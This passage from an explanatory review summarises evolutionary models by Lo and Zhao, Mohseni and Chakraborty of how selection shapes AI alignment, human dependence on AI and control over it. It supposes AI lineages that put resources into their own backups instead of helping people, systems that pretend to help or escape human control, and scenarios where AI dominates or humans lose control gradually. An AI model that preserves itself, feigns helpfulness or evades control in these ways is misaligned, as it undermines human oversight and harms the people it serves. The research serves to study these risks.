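A lineage could invest in its own backups instead of helping people. In the example, with perfect accuracy, helping yields ten units of recovery for each unit of earnings. Once backups yield more than ten, selection favours lineages that invest everything in backups, and alignment drops directly to zero. Lo and Zhao also describe how *h* can rise without new technology. If the number of copies doubles while people can restore only as many as before, each copy can expect half as much help, so *h* doubles.

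People might also stop judging which AI systems are helpful. Judging takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from the result, those who make no effort do best. Judging can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people are already doing it.

Partial alignment may also be too little to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, unhelpful activity makes it shrink, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common. If the harm per copy is half the benefit and the effects have no upper limit, more than a third of the copies must be helpful for the human population to grow. When *h* is 0.2, selection makes at most 31% of them helpful. If the AI population can outgrow the human population without human help, the human population eventually declines towards zero,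 even though nearly a third of AI activity still helps people.

An AI population that cannot restore itself at all is much safer. If it harmed people so much that their numbers fell, fewer people would be left to repair it, and each failure would shrink the AI population further until people recovered. This supports part of Butler's conjecture, since complete dependence keeps humanity alive, though possibly through repeated declines.

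Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of parameter values, all with AI that could not restore itself, and selection produced enough alignment in 2.4% of them. They warn that this is not a forecast. The figure rose to 36% when people rewarded helpful systems in normal times as well as after failures, with a reward worth 20% of a copy's earnings. The least supported part of the model is the link between AI activity and the size of the human population, which Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive from anything about food, work or health.

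### Too little independence for control

An appendix to the paper applies the same reasoning to people. Some keep the ability to live without AI, and others rely on it. Keeping that ability has a cost, because people who use AI do better in normal times. When AI fails, however, only independent people have children. If *p* is now the chance of such a failure in a human generation, *c* the cost of independence and *f* the share of independent people, the long-run growth rate is

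*p* log[*f*(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c* or, if *p* is larger than *c*, when everyone is independent. Lo and Zhao then assume that people can penalise unhelpful AI systems only in proportion to their independence. If a fully independent population could cut the growth of such systems by 50%, one that is 30% independent could cut it by 15%.

Helpful AI systems outgrow unhelpful ones only if the penalty is larger than the cost of helping. With a cost of 20% and a maximum penalty of 50%, at least 40% of people must be independent, even if they never misjudge an AI system. The table assumes that independence costs 30% and that AI goes through 50 cycles per human generation.

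| Chance that AI fails in a cycle | Chance of a failure in a human generation | Independent people | Penalty they can impose | More than the 20% cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 32% | 16% | No |
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 8% | 4% | No |

In the middle row, nearly a third of people can still live without AI, but that is too few to control it. As failures become rarer, independence and the penalty shrink towards zero. People lose control because AI is reliable, without anyone deciding to give up control. Lo and Zhao compare this to gradual disempowerment.

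More cycles in a human generation mean more chances for something to fail, which keeps more people independent. At a failure rate of 1% per cycle, 13 cycles in a generation are enough to preserve control, but at 0.2% it takes 64. Current cycles last three months to a year, so a generation contains 25 to 120 of them.

The model exaggerates the harm of a failure. It assumes that a failure stops everyone who relies on AI from having children, which would be among the worst disasters in history. This exaggeration favours independence. If people who relied on AI still had half as many children as usual during a failure, the same method would give no independent people, even in the top row. A more realistic version would therefore leave people with less control, unless they had other reasons to stay independent.

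The model describes what happens if nobody looks beyond their own immediate advantage, but people and institutions might well have other reasons to limit their reliance on AI. Children do not simply inherit that reliance, and a hospital can decide to keep its staff in practice at working without AI after reading about one failure elsewhere. Lo and Zhao suggest that institutions may have to maintain more independence than individuals would choose. European rules on exit plans do this in a limited way for banks.

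### Accurate judgement and harsh penalties

For now, people control AI more directly, because they choose which systems to run and copy. Lo and Zhao find that harsher penalties do not always favor helpful systems. In one example, helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and people misjudge one system in ten. Systems that really help grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore people grow faster. Above it, mistaken penalties slow helpful systems so much that those pretending to help grow faster.

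This conflicts with Mohseni's model, in which larger sanctions are always safer because nobody punishes an aligned system by mistake and no misaligned system can give up some of its payoff to look aligned. If people in Lo and Zhao's example misjudged only one system in twenty, any penalty above about 11% would favour real help. Together, the models suggest that governments and companies should improve their tests of AI systems before increasing penalties.

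Alignment that depends on control can fade once control ends. If people treated all systems alike and helping reduced growth by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful lineages to unhelpful ones would typically fall to about 8% of its starting value in 50 cycles. If people kept restoring the helpful ones, the change would be far slower. In three examples of this, AI populations took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to come close to the level that selection favoured. Lo and Zhao want people to set up accurate evaluation and reliable support for helpful systems while they still decide which systems spread. However, their model doesn't let people change the rules later, though they would have many chances to do so over centuries.

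### Conditional mutualism

In April 2026 Somyajit Chakraborty of Shanghai Jiao Tong University proposed a more hopeful account in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*. Chakraborty argues that the ideal should be "conditional mutualism under governance" rather than obedience. People and AI would both benefit, while institutions would keep the relationship fair and reversible. AI could develop within limits, people could challenge its decisions, and several bodies would share oversight so that no single failure would be decisive.

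Chakraborty simulated this with four quantities: human welfare, AI development, governance and conflict. A score near 1 means that the first three are high and conflict is low. The score was 0.99 with moderate governance, 0.32 with none and 0.35 with excessive governance. Without governance, AI came to dominate. Excessive governance prevented this, but also prevented most of the benefit. Under excessive governance, the system also took 85 units of time to recover from a shock to its institutions, compared with less than 8 under moderate governance.

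The outcome depended heavily on the simulation's starting conditions. Of 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a lasting state with little benefit. Initial AI development mattered most. When it was high, AI usually dominated regardless of the initial level of governance, so the simulation also suggests that institutions may come too late.

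The hopeful result depends on two assumptions in Chakraborty's model. AI development slows itself as it grows, which prevents runaway growth, and people always supply something AI needs. In Mohseni's terms, the goals are limited and θ never approaches 1. Mohseni's model also allows lasting mutualism under those conditions, so the two papers disagree mainly about what AI will be like.

Mohseni assumes that AI will stop needing people, because AI may learn to do all human work and robots may take over the supply chain for computing. Neither Mohseni nor Lo and Zhao establish that this will happen, and Mohseni grants that AI's dependence on people may not end if new tasks for people keep appearing. Mohseni recommends that researchers track this dependence directly by measuring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, alongside their tests of what AI can do.
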